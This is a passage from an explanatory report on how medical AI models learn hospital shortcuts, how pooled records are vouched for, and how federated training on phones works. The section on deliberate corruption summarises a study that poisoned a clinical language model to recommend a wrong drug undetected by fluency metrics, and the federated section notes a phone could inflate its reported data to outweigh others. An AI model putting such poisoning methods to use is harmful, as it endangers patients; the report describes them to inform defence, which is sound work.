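| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The stronger a clue the hospital was to the disease, the better the network scored on the pooled test, but its score on the Indiana data did not improve. When the hospitals had equal rates of the disease, the two scores were nearly the same.

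Shortcuts can also arise inside one hospital. A network correctly identified whether each portable scan in the test came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency scans with inverted colours, so air looked white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the images, which the trainer in a federated project cannot do.

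### COVID-19 collections with one source for the sick

In 2020, many teams trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. They had few X-rays of the new disease, so they often took those from one public collection and the other X-rays from an older one. This makes p equal to 1 and q equal to 0 in the formula above, so a model that recognises the collection can get a perfect score without using any information about the lungs.

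In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset by combining 408 COVID-19 images from websites and figures in scientific papers with the NIH's 112,120 pre-pandemic X-rays. Their networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

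The researchers also tested which features the networks relied on. When they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one, the prediction for each moved towards the other diagnosis, much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the network's score for COVID-19, because patients in the COVID-19 collection tended to be positioned that way.

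The fall in performance remained when DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish data, counting a scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. They did this to test whether the Spanish scans were simply harder than those in scientific papers, which may show unusually clear cases. Simpler networks did no better.

Other teams used healthy or pneumonia images from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) point out that a model trained on these images could learn to tell children from adults by chest size.

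One study left out the children's images and cropped every scan to the lungs, which removed most of the markers at the edges. A network trained on COVID-19 scans from Germany and pneumonia scans from the NIH still had an AUC of 1.00 on new scans from the same two sources, but 0.38 on scans from other hospitals. An AUC below 0.5 means the network ranked patients worse than chance, so the shortcut it learned in training was misleading at the other hospitals.

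Taking both groups from the same region helped only partly. When Ben Ahmed and colleagues used Valencia for both, the AUC was 0.96 on sources used in training and 0.63 on others. DeGrave and colleagues also found a large drop in performance with this pairing. Their two Spanish collections came from different periods and only partly from the same hospitals, so the scans could still differ in ways unrelated to the disease.

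### Tissue models that sort by medical centre

Pathology foundation models are a good test of whether larger and more varied training data than the hasty COVID-19 datasets would solve the problem. Developers train these networks, sometimes on millions of tissue slides, without diagnostic labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a hospital or company can then train a small classifier on these numbers for a particular diagnosis. Images are "neighbours" if the network gives them similar numbers.

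de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 nearest neighbours. They divided the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre and called the result the robustness index. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74. A simple classifier that used Phikon-v2's numbers identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

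A model can encode the centre a patch came from without making mistakes because of it, so de Jong and colleagues also examined patches whose cancer type the classifier got wrong. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the patch, compared with the fifth expected if the centre did not matter.

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark that extended the test to 20 models, 28 tissue and cancer classes and 34 medical centres. Its revised index, which runs from 0 to 1, includes only neighbours that share either a patch's tissue class or its medical centre, but not both, and gives the proportion that share its class. No model scored 1. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) give the range as 0.463 to 0.877 in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*.

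According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed PathoROB with the company Aignostics and others, the hospital could be identified from the models' numbers with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one test, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the training data had linked the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. Aignostics sells pathology models and uses the benchmark to promote them, but the code and data are public, so competitors can check the results.

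More training data seems to help. Ebbert and Della Corte report a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness in PathoROB. Making the network larger helps less reliably. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology models on deliberately altered images and found that medium-sized models were at least as robust as larger ones.

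### Correcting the models by fine-tuning

Retraining a foundation model from scratch is expensive, so Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026) tried to correct existing models with a short additional round of training. The team, from the pathology AI company Waiv, applied the method to ten models. The table shows the PathoROB index before and after for six of them, and the average for all ten. Camelyon, one of the benchmark's datasets, contains lymph-node images from breast cancer patients at five Dutch centres, none of which the team used in fine-tuning.

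| Model | All datasets, before | After | Camelyon, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Phikon | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Average of all ten | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2 clustered Camelyon images mainly by medical centre, regardless of whether the tissue contained a tumour. After fine-tuning, the clusters separated tumour from normal tissue, and images from different centres were mixed together.

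Removing information about the laboratory doesn't seem to have removed information about the disease. The models' average score on 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours and predicting mutations, rose from 54.9 to 56.6, though a few models got slightly worse on other tests. Filiot and colleagues caution that the index describes how a model arranges images, not how accurate a classifier built on the model would be at a new hospital.

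The index has a further weakness. It ignores any patch whose nearest neighbours all match it in both class and centre or in neither. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that on Camelyon this excluded more than half of the patches for every model they tested, and different patches for different models. Their alternative gives every patch a score. They measure its average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other centres, d₁, and to the five nearest of a different class from its own centre, d₂:

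margin = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

A negative margin means the patch is closer to the wrong kind of tissue from its own hospital than to the right kind from elsewhere. All 20 models had such patches. The share with a margin of zero or less ranged from 9.2% for GenBio-PathFM to 99.3% for Hibou-L. The two measures ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the old index is still useful for choosing a model, but a model with a good average can still have many patches at risk.

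Grisi and colleagues then trained classifiers on data in which they deliberately linked the diagnosis to the centre. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, which suggests that the arrangement of images matters for diagnosis. The researchers tested the original models, not Waiv's corrected versions.

### Balancing labels and correcting stains

Trainers can also change the data, most directly by giving every hospital the same disease rate, as Zech and colleagues did in their 5% / 5% training set. This means discarding a lot of data when the real rates differ as much as they do at hospitals A and B. To bring A down to B's rate of 1%, a trainer would have to discard the scans of 2,929 of A's 3,000 ill patients. Bringing B up to A's 30% would mean discarding the scans of 9,667 of B's 9,900 healthy patients, leaving only 333 scans from B.

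Balancing often helped in Compton and colleagues' experiments, but it sometimes produced a worse model than training on the unbalanced data or a single hospital's data. Losing so many scans is one possible reason. Another is that a model can still use an image's hospital of origin to interpret it. If a grey area means fluid on one hospital's scanner and nothing on the other's, a model that recognises the scanner will do well at both hospitals but may fail at a third. Balancing by hospital also doesn't prevent shortcuts based on differences between departments.

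Developers often try to remove colour differences between tissue slides. Howard and colleagues trained a network to recognise which site had supplied a slide, and its average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. After they adjusted all slides to a common colour standard, the average AUC was still above 0.85 with every method they tried. Even converting the slides to greyscale did not hide the site, because texture also differs between sites.

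Adding variety to the training data may work better than removing it. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Adding a few differently stained slides to the training data made the models more robust. A laboratory can produce such slides by staining the same tissue in several ways, which changes the colour but not the diagnosis.

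### Why a random split hides the fault

Developers usually test a model on records they set aside at random before training. With hospitals A and B, a random fifth of the pool would contain about 2,000 scans from each, with 600 ill patients at A and 20 at B. These are the same rates as in the training data, so the rule that uses only the hospital again gets an AUC of 0.78. A larger random test set would estimate the same AUC more precisely.

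The developer can get a less misleading result by computing the AUC separately for each hospital, which would give 0.5 for the rule. This requires no new data, only a record of which hospital each scan came from. Separate AUCs can still miss shortcuts within a hospital, such as Mount Sinai's inverted colours.

A stricter test uses only slides from hospitals that the model wasn't trained on. Howard and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which mixes slides from all sites at random, for networks predicting features such as mutations, tumour stage and survival. In both cases they divided the slides into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third. When they kept each site's slides in one group, the AUC was 0.069 lower on average, and 20 of the 56 features that the networks had seemed able to predict were no longer detectable.

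For some of these features, the networks had probably learned little except which site a slide came from. But a lower score at a new hospital can have other causes. Even a model that relies only on real signs of disease would do worse if the patients there were older or their cases were harder to recognise.

Individual patients can create the same problem on a smaller scale. Ebbert and Della Corte cite an earlier finding that accuracy estimates can be up to 41% too high when patches from one patient appear in both the training and test data. They also tested seven pathology models on prostate tissue from nine patients at one hospital. Classifiers were 20 to 27 percentage points less accurate on a slide excluded from training than on new patches from a slide used in training. Testing on hospitals excluded from training usually solves this problem too, since most patients' slides come from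 one hospital.

Testing at one outside hospital may not reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed between sick and healthy scans in the same way in both of their datasets, so a shortcut may also explain part of the performance that their networks kept at new hospitals. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. A developer who tests at several hospitals with different equipment and disease rates is less likely to miss a shared shortcut, but each hospital needs enough ill patients to measure performance precisely. With 39 cases at Indiana, the true AUC of Zech and colleagues' pooled network could have been anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89.

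### When more hospitals help

Compton and colleagues tested whether adding data from a second hospital improves a model. They trained networks on one or two of the four X-ray collections for nine labels. They divided the test scans into four groups, the ill and the healthy at each of two hospitals, and compared accuracy in the worst-performing group. Adding the second hospital's data lowered that accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included scans from that hospital.

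In 37 of the 47 comparisons, the change was consistent with the model using the hospital as a shortcut for diagnosis. Accuracy rose for ill patients at the hospital with more disease and for healthy patients at the other, and fell for everyone else. Part of the benefit in the remaining comparisons came from having more scans. When the researchers kept the total number of scans fixed, adding a hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy in 51% of comparisons.

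Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped networks detect an enlarged heart, which is fairly easy to see on an X-ray, but it seldom helped with pneumonia and often did harm. When a disease is easy to recognise, relying on the hospital's mark improves a network's predictions less. Adding a hospital also did harm more often when its disease rate was lower than the first hospital's. But a hospital with many ill patients can help a great deal if the first had too few for the network to learn what the disease looks like.

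Data from new hospitals can also weaken an existing shortcut if it includes both sick and healthy patients, or if it breaks the link between a diagnosis and a single source. Ben Ahmed and colleagues trained a network on COVID-19 scans from one source and pneumonia scans from another, then added 80 more scans of each disease from two new sources. The network became more accurate on scans from the new sources, but they could not tell whether it had begun to recognise the disease or had only learned to recognise two more hospitals, because maps of the image areas it relied on were inconclusive.

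## Who vouches for records pooled from many hospitals

Even when every record is accurate, a model can learn to recognize the hospital instead of the disease. Trainers also usually can't tell whether the records are accurate. If a nurse weighs a patient at 70 kg and types 170, anyone at the bedside can see that the number is wrong. But the people who later train a model on the record never meet the patient, and privacy rules forbid them from finding out who it was.

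### From the bedside to the model

The nurse and authorised colleagues who open the patient's file can correct the entry. The hospital also translates its entries into standard codes so that other institutions can read them. A mistake at this step can do more damage than a typing error because it affects every record of the same kind. If a hospital measures blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre but labels the results as millimoles per litre, every reading is 18 times too high.

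The record then passes to parties who know less about the patient but can still change the data. In some pools, one company fills several of these roles.

| Who holds the record | What they can change | Can they check it against the patient's file? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The entry itself | Yes, and they can examine the patient again |
| Hospital | Corrections, billing codes and the translation into standard codes | Yes |
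| Vendor of the records software | How the software stores, converts and sends each entry | Only if the hospital gives it access |
| Data intermediary | Which records it merges, removes or blurs for privacy | No, it has to ask the hospital |
| Model trainer | Which records it filters out and how it groups values | No |

In the United States, the privacy law HIPAA lets a hospital share records for research without each patient's consent if it first removes names and other direct identifiers. The recipient must promise not to identify or contact anyone. These rules protect patients, but a trainer who notices an odd body weight in a record can't look up the patient to check it. Someone at the hospital has to do that, so the trainer depends on an intermediary that knows which hospital to ask and is willing to ask it.

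### Surgisphere's 671 hospitals

In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of COVID-19 patients treated with the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. The data came from Surgisphere, a small Illinois company that claimed to hold records of 96,032 patients from 671 hospitals. The heart-medicine news site TCTMD reported in *COVID-19 Upset* that the study linked the drug to significantly higher risks of death in hospital. The World Health Organization stopped recruiting patients for the hydroxychloroquine part of its trial. It resumed after a safety board found no cause for concern, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*.

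Other researchers soon asked how such a small company could have collected so many records so quickly. Three of the study's four authors then arranged an independent review, with the consent of the fourth, Surgisphere's founder Sapan Desai. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) write in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that the review was meant to establish where the database came from. Surgisphere would not give the reviewers the full dataset, its client contracts or its full audit report. It said this would break client agreements and confidentiality requirements, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (2020). The three authors wrote that they could "no longer vouch" for the data, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in June. *The New England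 Journal of Medicine* retracted a second study based on Surgisphere data.

This was a clinical study, but a developer who had licensed the same database to train an AI model would have had the same problem, and nothing about the trained model would have revealed it.

The refusal alone didn't prove that the records were false, because an honest intermediary might also have to refuse to share patient data. But asking a hospital whether it supplies a database reveals nothing about any patient, and apparently nobody involved in publishing the study had asked. Journalists at *The Guardian* later contacted seven Australian hospitals whose cooperation Surgisphere would have needed to reach its Australian patient numbers. All seven denied any role and said they had never heard of the company, according to BioEdge.

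Every record in the database came through one company that nobody could check, so N, the number of pooled sources, was effectively 1 rather than the apparent 671. Comparing the supposed hospitals with each other would not have helped, because whoever controls the whole database can make their records agree.

A Dutch project from the same period, which pooled the records of COVID-19 patients in intensive care, shows that checking with the hospitals was possible. According to *The Dutch Data Warehouse*, two clinicians independently checked how the project had translated each hospital's data. The team plotted the values from all hospitals side by side to find faulty translations, and raised inconsistencies with the hospital that had supplied the data. Such a plot would reveal the blood-sugar error immediately, but probably not one patient's wrong weight.

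### Epic's Cosmos

Epic, an American company that sells records software to hospitals, runs one of the largest pools of patient records. Epic's *Cosmos*, the pool's website, lists 2,334 hospitals, 51,900 clinics and 310 million patients. The hospitals and clinics belong to far fewer organisations, since one health system can run dozens of hospitals. Howat, Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation*, counted 337 organisations in April 2025, nearly all in the United States and the rest in Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. Several of the paper's authors work for Epic.

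Joining is voluntary. Software at each hospital removes direct identifiers, encrypts the records and sends them to Epic. It also sends a scrambled patient number, which lets Epic combine one person's records from different hospitals without knowing who the person is.

Before anyone can use a new organisation's data, Epic and the organisation compare it with standards for similar institutions. Howat and colleagues published some of the limits for hospital admissions. More than 95% of admissions must have an admission time and a discharge time. Fewer than 1% may have a discharge before the patient's birth or an admission after the patient's death, and fewer than 1% may last longer than a year. If an organisation misses a limit, it must correct its codes or settings. Epic has repeated these checks every quarter.

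The limits are designed to catch broken data feeds. A hospital with 100,000 admissions could have nearly 1,000 patients admitted after their deaths and still pass. The checks are even less suited to catching a plausible false entry, whether it is a typing error or a deliberate attempt to mislead a model.

Employees of contributing organisations and of affiliated universities can apply for access. They must declare their funding, and projects with outside money need approval from both Epic and a council that the participants elect. Epic's *Cosmos Governance* gives the council 15 members. Howat and colleagues report that 5,143 people had access by early 2026, and that 1,081 of them could use the tools for analysing individual patients' records. These records can't leave Epic's system. UC Davis Health tells its researchers that they can take out only summary data and images, after Epic has reviewed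 them by hand.

Epic makes the individual records harder to trace by moving all of a patient's dates forward by the same random amount, limiting locations to the US state and adding random noise to some values. These steps can also hide faults. If a ward's scales were broken for one week in March, the false weights would be scattered over other dates, and a researcher might never notice that they had a common cause. Howat and colleagues say that users can't re-identify patients to check findings against the patients' files.

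Epic's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025), in a version written for a health system in North Carolina, also prohibits Cosmos users from trying to identify the patients, clinicians or organisations behind the records. Researchers can leave out a source whose data look faulty, according to Howat and colleagues, but only Epic could then tell the hospital. Hospital staff can also find some faults themselves by comparing their hospital's quality scores with those of the whole pool.

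Under the agreement, Epic also does not guarantee that the records are accurate. It provides Cosmos "AS IS", without any warranty, and limits its total liability to the health system to $100,000. A sample agreement for individual users disclaims warranties from everyone involved, including the hospitals that contributed the data. If a hospital leaves, its past records stay in the pool. This version of the agreement dates from when Cosmos had about 250 million patients, so the terms may have changed since.

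Cosmos is still much easier to verify than Surgisphere's database. Participants elect the council, many participants are publicly named, and thousands of their employees use the data. An invented hospital would be hard to hide from all these people, though they could easily miss a patient's weight that was invented or mistyped.

### Models trained on Cosmos

Epic also trains models on the pool, so it is vendor, intermediary and trainer. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, turned the records of 118 million patients into sequences totalling 115 billion events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. They trained a model to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. To estimate a patient's risk of a stroke, for example, the model generates many possible futures for that patient and the share that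 include a stroke is the estimate. The model matched or outperformed single-task models on most of 78 tasks.

A version from August 2026 uses data from 191 million patients, 49 million of them children. Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, discard weights above 1,400 pounds (635 kg), heights above 9 feet (2.74 m) and systolic blood pressures above 370 mmHg. If a patient who weighs 70 kg is recorded as weighing 170 kg, these limits would keep the error. Stricter limits would catch more errors but would also remove real patients who weigh that much, so a model would learn nothing about them.

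Missing records are harder to filter than wrong ones. Hospitals reliably record deaths on their own premises, but a patient who dies at home may stop appearing in the data. The new model marks the end of such a record as the end of observation and does not assume that the patient is alive. For adults leaving an outpatient visit, it predicted death within a year with an AUC of 0.921 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Because the test counted only recorded deaths, this figure partly measures how well the model predicts whether a death will be recorded.

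Nagarathnam and colleagues tested the model on the 10% of patients they had held out of training. They divided the data by patient, not by hospital, so both parts could contain the same hospital's faulty codes. A model that had learned a coding error would be scored as correct for reproducing it. The researchers recommend further tests in new settings and at individual hospitals before routine clinical use.

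Data from Cosmos already reach doctors in another way. TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026) describes a feature that shows clinicians how similar patients responded to different treatments, and reports that 60 organisations had adopted it early. The clinicians' decisions become new records in Cosmos. If an error in the pooled data makes a treatment look better than it is, doctors may prescribe it more often, and later models will learn from those prescriptions.

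### NHS England's Foresight and the question of permission

In England, a similar model led to a dispute over who may approve training on patients' records. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight on the records of about 57 million people. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, these records cover more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023, including hospital admissions and vaccinations. The data and the model stay inside a secure system run by NHS England. Amazon and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to either. The researchers call the dataset broad but shallow because it lacks doctors' notes, blood tests and scans.

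Some of the data came from general practitioners (GPs), who had shared it for research on COVID-19. The BMA, the doctors' union, and the Royal College of GPs said they had not known anyone was using it to train an AI model. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, they asked NHS England to stop the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. The project was still on hold in mid-July 2025.

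Both sides had a reasonable case. NHS England said that the project had gone through a strict approval process, involved members of the public and kept to COVID-19 research. RCGP (2025) pointed out that GPs are the legal controllers of their patients' data and must answer to patients for how others use it. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner that a project approved in 2020 to study COVID-19 and heart disease had expanded to cover other work.

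Patients had little say. According to DESIblitz, NHS England said data protection law did not apply because the data was anonymous. People who had refused to let their GP share data were left out, but other ways of opting out had no effect. Legal experts objected that removing identifiers doesn't make data fully anonymous. Someone who knows a few facts about a patient may be able to recognise that patient's record if it contains enough dates and diagnoses.

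The dispute was about permission, but it also matters for accuracy. GPs know, for example, that their practice changed how it recorded asthma in 2021. If they don't know that somebody is training a model on the records, they have no reason to mention the change.

The health department has since drafted an instruction to NHS England to reuse the COVID-only data for other purposes, according to a December 2025 bulletin from medConfidential (2025). GPs can also withdraw some of their data, as newspapers have done with their websites. In 2026, during a separate dispute over GP contracts, the BMA told practices to stop honouring voluntary agreements to share data for purposes other than care. If more practices withdraw data in some regions than in others, the remaining data will represent the country less well.

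### Training together without moving the records

Hospitals can avoid handing over records by using federated learning, in which each hospital trains its own copy of a shared model and sends a coordinator only the changes to that copy. The records stay with the people who can check them against patients' files.

Few hospitals see enough patients with glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain tumour, to train a good model alone. The Federated Tumor Segmentation project, which published its results in 2022, trained a model to outline these tumours using scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. The model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons can target.

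The coordinator of such a project sees the changes to the model, the number of patients each hospital says it used and the scores it reports. It can't see the scans or the outlines that local experts drew on them. Suppose the model scores well at 70 hospitals and badly at one. The patients there may have unusual tumours, the scanner may be different, or somebody may have drawn the outlines wrongly. If the outlines are wrong, the model could be right and still score badly. The coordinator has to call the hospital and rely on someone there to look. If it excludes the hospital without asking, it may lose the patients the model most needs to learn from.

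Before a hospital joins, a coordinator can check how it prepares its data. The European network EHDEN does this for medical studies in which partners analyse their own records and share only results. EHDEN doesn't train a shared model, but its coordinators, like those of projects that do, can't see patient records. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Through a Federated Health Data Network (EHDEN)* describes how each partner converts its records to a common format and runs a program that tests them for errors. A committee then reviews the translation of codes and the program's report.

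Partners ran the program a median of three times. The first runs mostly found records that broke the rules of the common format, and later ones found mistakes in translating local codes. Partners also adjusted the program's limits to suit their own data, reasonably, since a children's hospital should not fail because it has no elderly patients. But a partner could also relax a limit that had found a real fault, and the committee would have to judge from the report whether the change was justified.

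### Tests of deliberate corruption

Errors like these are accidental. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) tested deliberate corruption of a clinical model, using BioGPT, a language model for biomedical text. The researchers trained one version further on 65,000 de-identified notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. They then trained both this version and the original on questions about treatment, after inserting a chosen term into the answers. In one example, the answer recommended mesna for pain instead of Tylenol. Mesna protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy and is not a painkiller.

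Both poisoned models used the inserted terms far more often than the clean models did. The researchers had written 44 test questions with a cancer specialist and expanded them to 1,936 question-answer pairs by adding synonyms. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on automatic measures of fluency and similarity to the correct answers, so those measures would not have warned a developer. A doctor reading the answers would probably have noticed the wrong drug.

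Das and colleagues altered the questions and answers, not the patients' notes. Their test therefore shows what someone who supplies examples for a late stage of training could do, but not how many false notes a person inside a hospital would need to write to get the same result. They also edited some models' internal numbers directly, which requires access to the model and is not data poisoning.

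There seems to be no publicly known case of someone corrupting hospital records to change a model. Far fewer people could write to these records than could edit a web page, because doing so requires a staff account or a break-in. But an attack would be hard to detect, since the trainer can't compare a record with the patient's file and the hospital may have no reason to look.

A dishonest organisation could corrupt more of the data than a single employee could. If the 337 organisations in Cosmos each supplied the same number of records and one sent only false ones, α would be about 0.003. A large health system, however, could supply a much bigger share of the records.

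### What the European Health Data Space will require

The EU is putting a public body between hospitals and those who train models, under the European Health Data Space, a law on sharing health records for treatment and for other purposes such as research. According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 26 March 2025. Most of its rules on research and other secondary uses apply only from 26 March 2029. Kennedys' *The European Health Data Space is in force* lists further stages in 2031, when genetic data is due to be included, and 2035.

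Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025), anyone who has to share records is a data holder. SPMS (2025), the Portuguese health ministry's digital agency, gives hospitals, insurers, research institutes and makers of health apps as examples. The regulation requires data holders to describe their datasets for a public catalogue and check each description at least once a year. When an access body requests data for an approved project, the data holder normally has three months to supply it.

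Each member state must set up at least one access body, which decides on applications, provides a secure system for working with the data and can fine those who break the rules. A trainer needs a data permit from this body to work with individual records. One application can cover data from several countries, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). The law allows training AI systems as part of scientific research but prohibits any attempt to identify patients.

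This would make another Surgisphere much less likely, because the access body gets the data from the hospitals themselves and knows which ones supplied it. It does less to ensure that individual records are accurate. Datasets collected with public money must have a quality label that covers, among other things, their completeness and accuracy. The hospital applies the label, and the access body can check it. A label for a whole dataset may show that a tenth of the weights are missing, but probably not that one of them is 100 kg too high.

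The law creates one route back to the patient. If researchers discover something important about a patient's health, they must tell the access body, which informs the hospital, and the hospital can contact the patient or their doctor. A hospital and an access body could use the same route to ask about a suspicious weight in a patient's record. But the duty covers only findings about health, so a trainer who suspects a typing error doesn't have to report it.

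## Data and model updates from phones and chat apps

A phone keyboard's model is trained on contributions from millions of people. If a contribution looks suspicious, the trainer can't call the person it came from, the way it could call a hospital. Chat data is easier to inspect because the developer holds the conversations, but any user can influence what the next model writes by rating answers.

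Gboard, Google's keyboard app, is the best-documented example. It had over a billion installations by 2018 (*Applied Federated Learning*, 2018). It uses small language models to correct typing and suggest the next word. Google uses federated learning to train every one of these models that learns from users' typing (Xu and Zhang, *Synthetic and federated*, 2025).

### One round of training

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that trains a phone keyboard's model in rounds. The server selects hundreds or thousands of available phones. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it briefly on phrases its owner typed, and sends back only the change to the model, called an update. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and starts the next round with a new selection of phones. If enough owners type "flat white"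 where the keyboard suggests "flat tyre", the model gradually learns to suggest "white" after "flat".

Let w be the model that the server sent out and w_k be phone k's version after training. The phone's update is then Δ_k = w_k − w. Federated averaging, the standard rule, weights each update by the amount of data behind it:

w_new = w + η × Σ (n_k / n) × Δ_k

Here n_k is the number of phrases that phone k trained on, n is the total for all phones in the round, and η is a step size that the server sets. The rule applies to each of the millions of numbers in the model. Suppose one phone with 300 phrases raises a number by 0.2 and another with 100 phrases lowers it by 0.2. If η is 1, the number rises by (300 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.2) / 400 = 0.1. Because each phone reports its own n_k, one phone could falsely report a million phrases and outweigh all the others. The server can prevent this by capping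 the weights or treating all phones equally.

The model learns from other text before the first round. In 2023, Google pretrained some Gboard models on C4, a corpus built from Common Crawl, so faults in web pages could reach the keyboard. Google has since added chats generated by a large language model. Xu and Zhang report that pretraining on these chats made next-word predictions 22.8% more accurate than pretraining on web text.

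### What owners, app makers and system makers control

The phone's owner decides what to type and can opt out of training in Gboard's settings. The app maker decides which phrases to store, which phones qualify and how the server combines their contributions. The maker of the operating system controls when an app may run in the background and can also provide a service that checks whether the phone and app are genuine. Each Gboard request carries a token from such a service, which helps keep out botnets (networks of hijacked devices) but can't show whether the owner types honestly. On Android, Google makes both Gboard and the operating system.

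Google has since moved the training off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the phone encrypts its typing data and uploads it. Only approved programs can decrypt the data, and they run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server whose contents even its operator can't read. Google lists the programs in a public log before any phone uploads data for them. Avent and colleagues' definition of federated learning requires raw data to stay on the device, so this system stretches the term. In 2024, Google proposed a definition based on who controls the use of the data instead of where it is.

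Apple collects usage signals only from people who opt in to its analytics program. To learn which descriptions people type when they create custom emoji, Apple checks whether a particular phrase has been used on each phone, and the phones sometimes send a random reply to hide whether it was. For email features, Apple uses a language model to write a large set of invented messages. Each phone selects the message most similar to a few of its owner's recent emails, and Apple uses the most popular selections to build training data, so owners influence the data without supplying any of its text.

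### Which phones take part

Gboard counts a phone as available when it is plugged in, on Wi-Fi and sufficiently charged. Daly and colleagues report that Google's older system trained a Japanese model in 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. The server never gave a task to 20.5 million phones, and another 6.5 million received one but never finished it, for example because the owner unplugged the phone.

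The server was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular hours. Someone who charges a phone at home every night had a better chance of taking part than someone who relies on mobile data and charges in the car. Older phones probably failed more often, since training took them longer. Weighting by n_k also gives more influence to people who type a lot.

Suppose 20% of users write in a regional dialect and their phones take part in training half as often as everyone else's. These users make up (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1), or about 11%, of the participants, no matter how many rounds are run.

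The new system reduces this bias because uploading requires much less work from a phone than training does. It collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally often. Most of the available phones that uploaded nothing had no suitable data, so people who rarely type in Japanese are still missing. The uploads also exclude phones that were never plugged in and on Wi-Fi at the same time during those days.

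### The mean, the median and the cap

Suppose 100 phones each send one number to update a model. Ninety-nine send 1 and one sends −1,000. The mean is (99 − 1,000) / 100 = −9.01, so one phone has reversed the direction of the update. The median, the middle value in sorted order, is still 1. Capping every value at ±2 before averaging turns −1,000 into −2 and gives a mean of (99 − 2) / 100 = 0.97.

Real updates contain many numbers, so trainers usually cap the length of the whole update, ‖Δ‖, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If ‖Δ‖ exceeds a limit τ, the server multiplies the update by τ / ‖Δ‖, which limits its influence without changing its direction.

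Both methods limit the influence of unusual values, which is a problem when honest users differ. Suppose 60 phones send 0 because their owners never type "flat white", and 40 send 5 because their owners often do. The mean is 2, but the median is 0, so the keyboard model learns nothing from 40% of its users. Capping the values at ±2 gives a mean of 0.8, so the model still learns the phrase, but more slowly.

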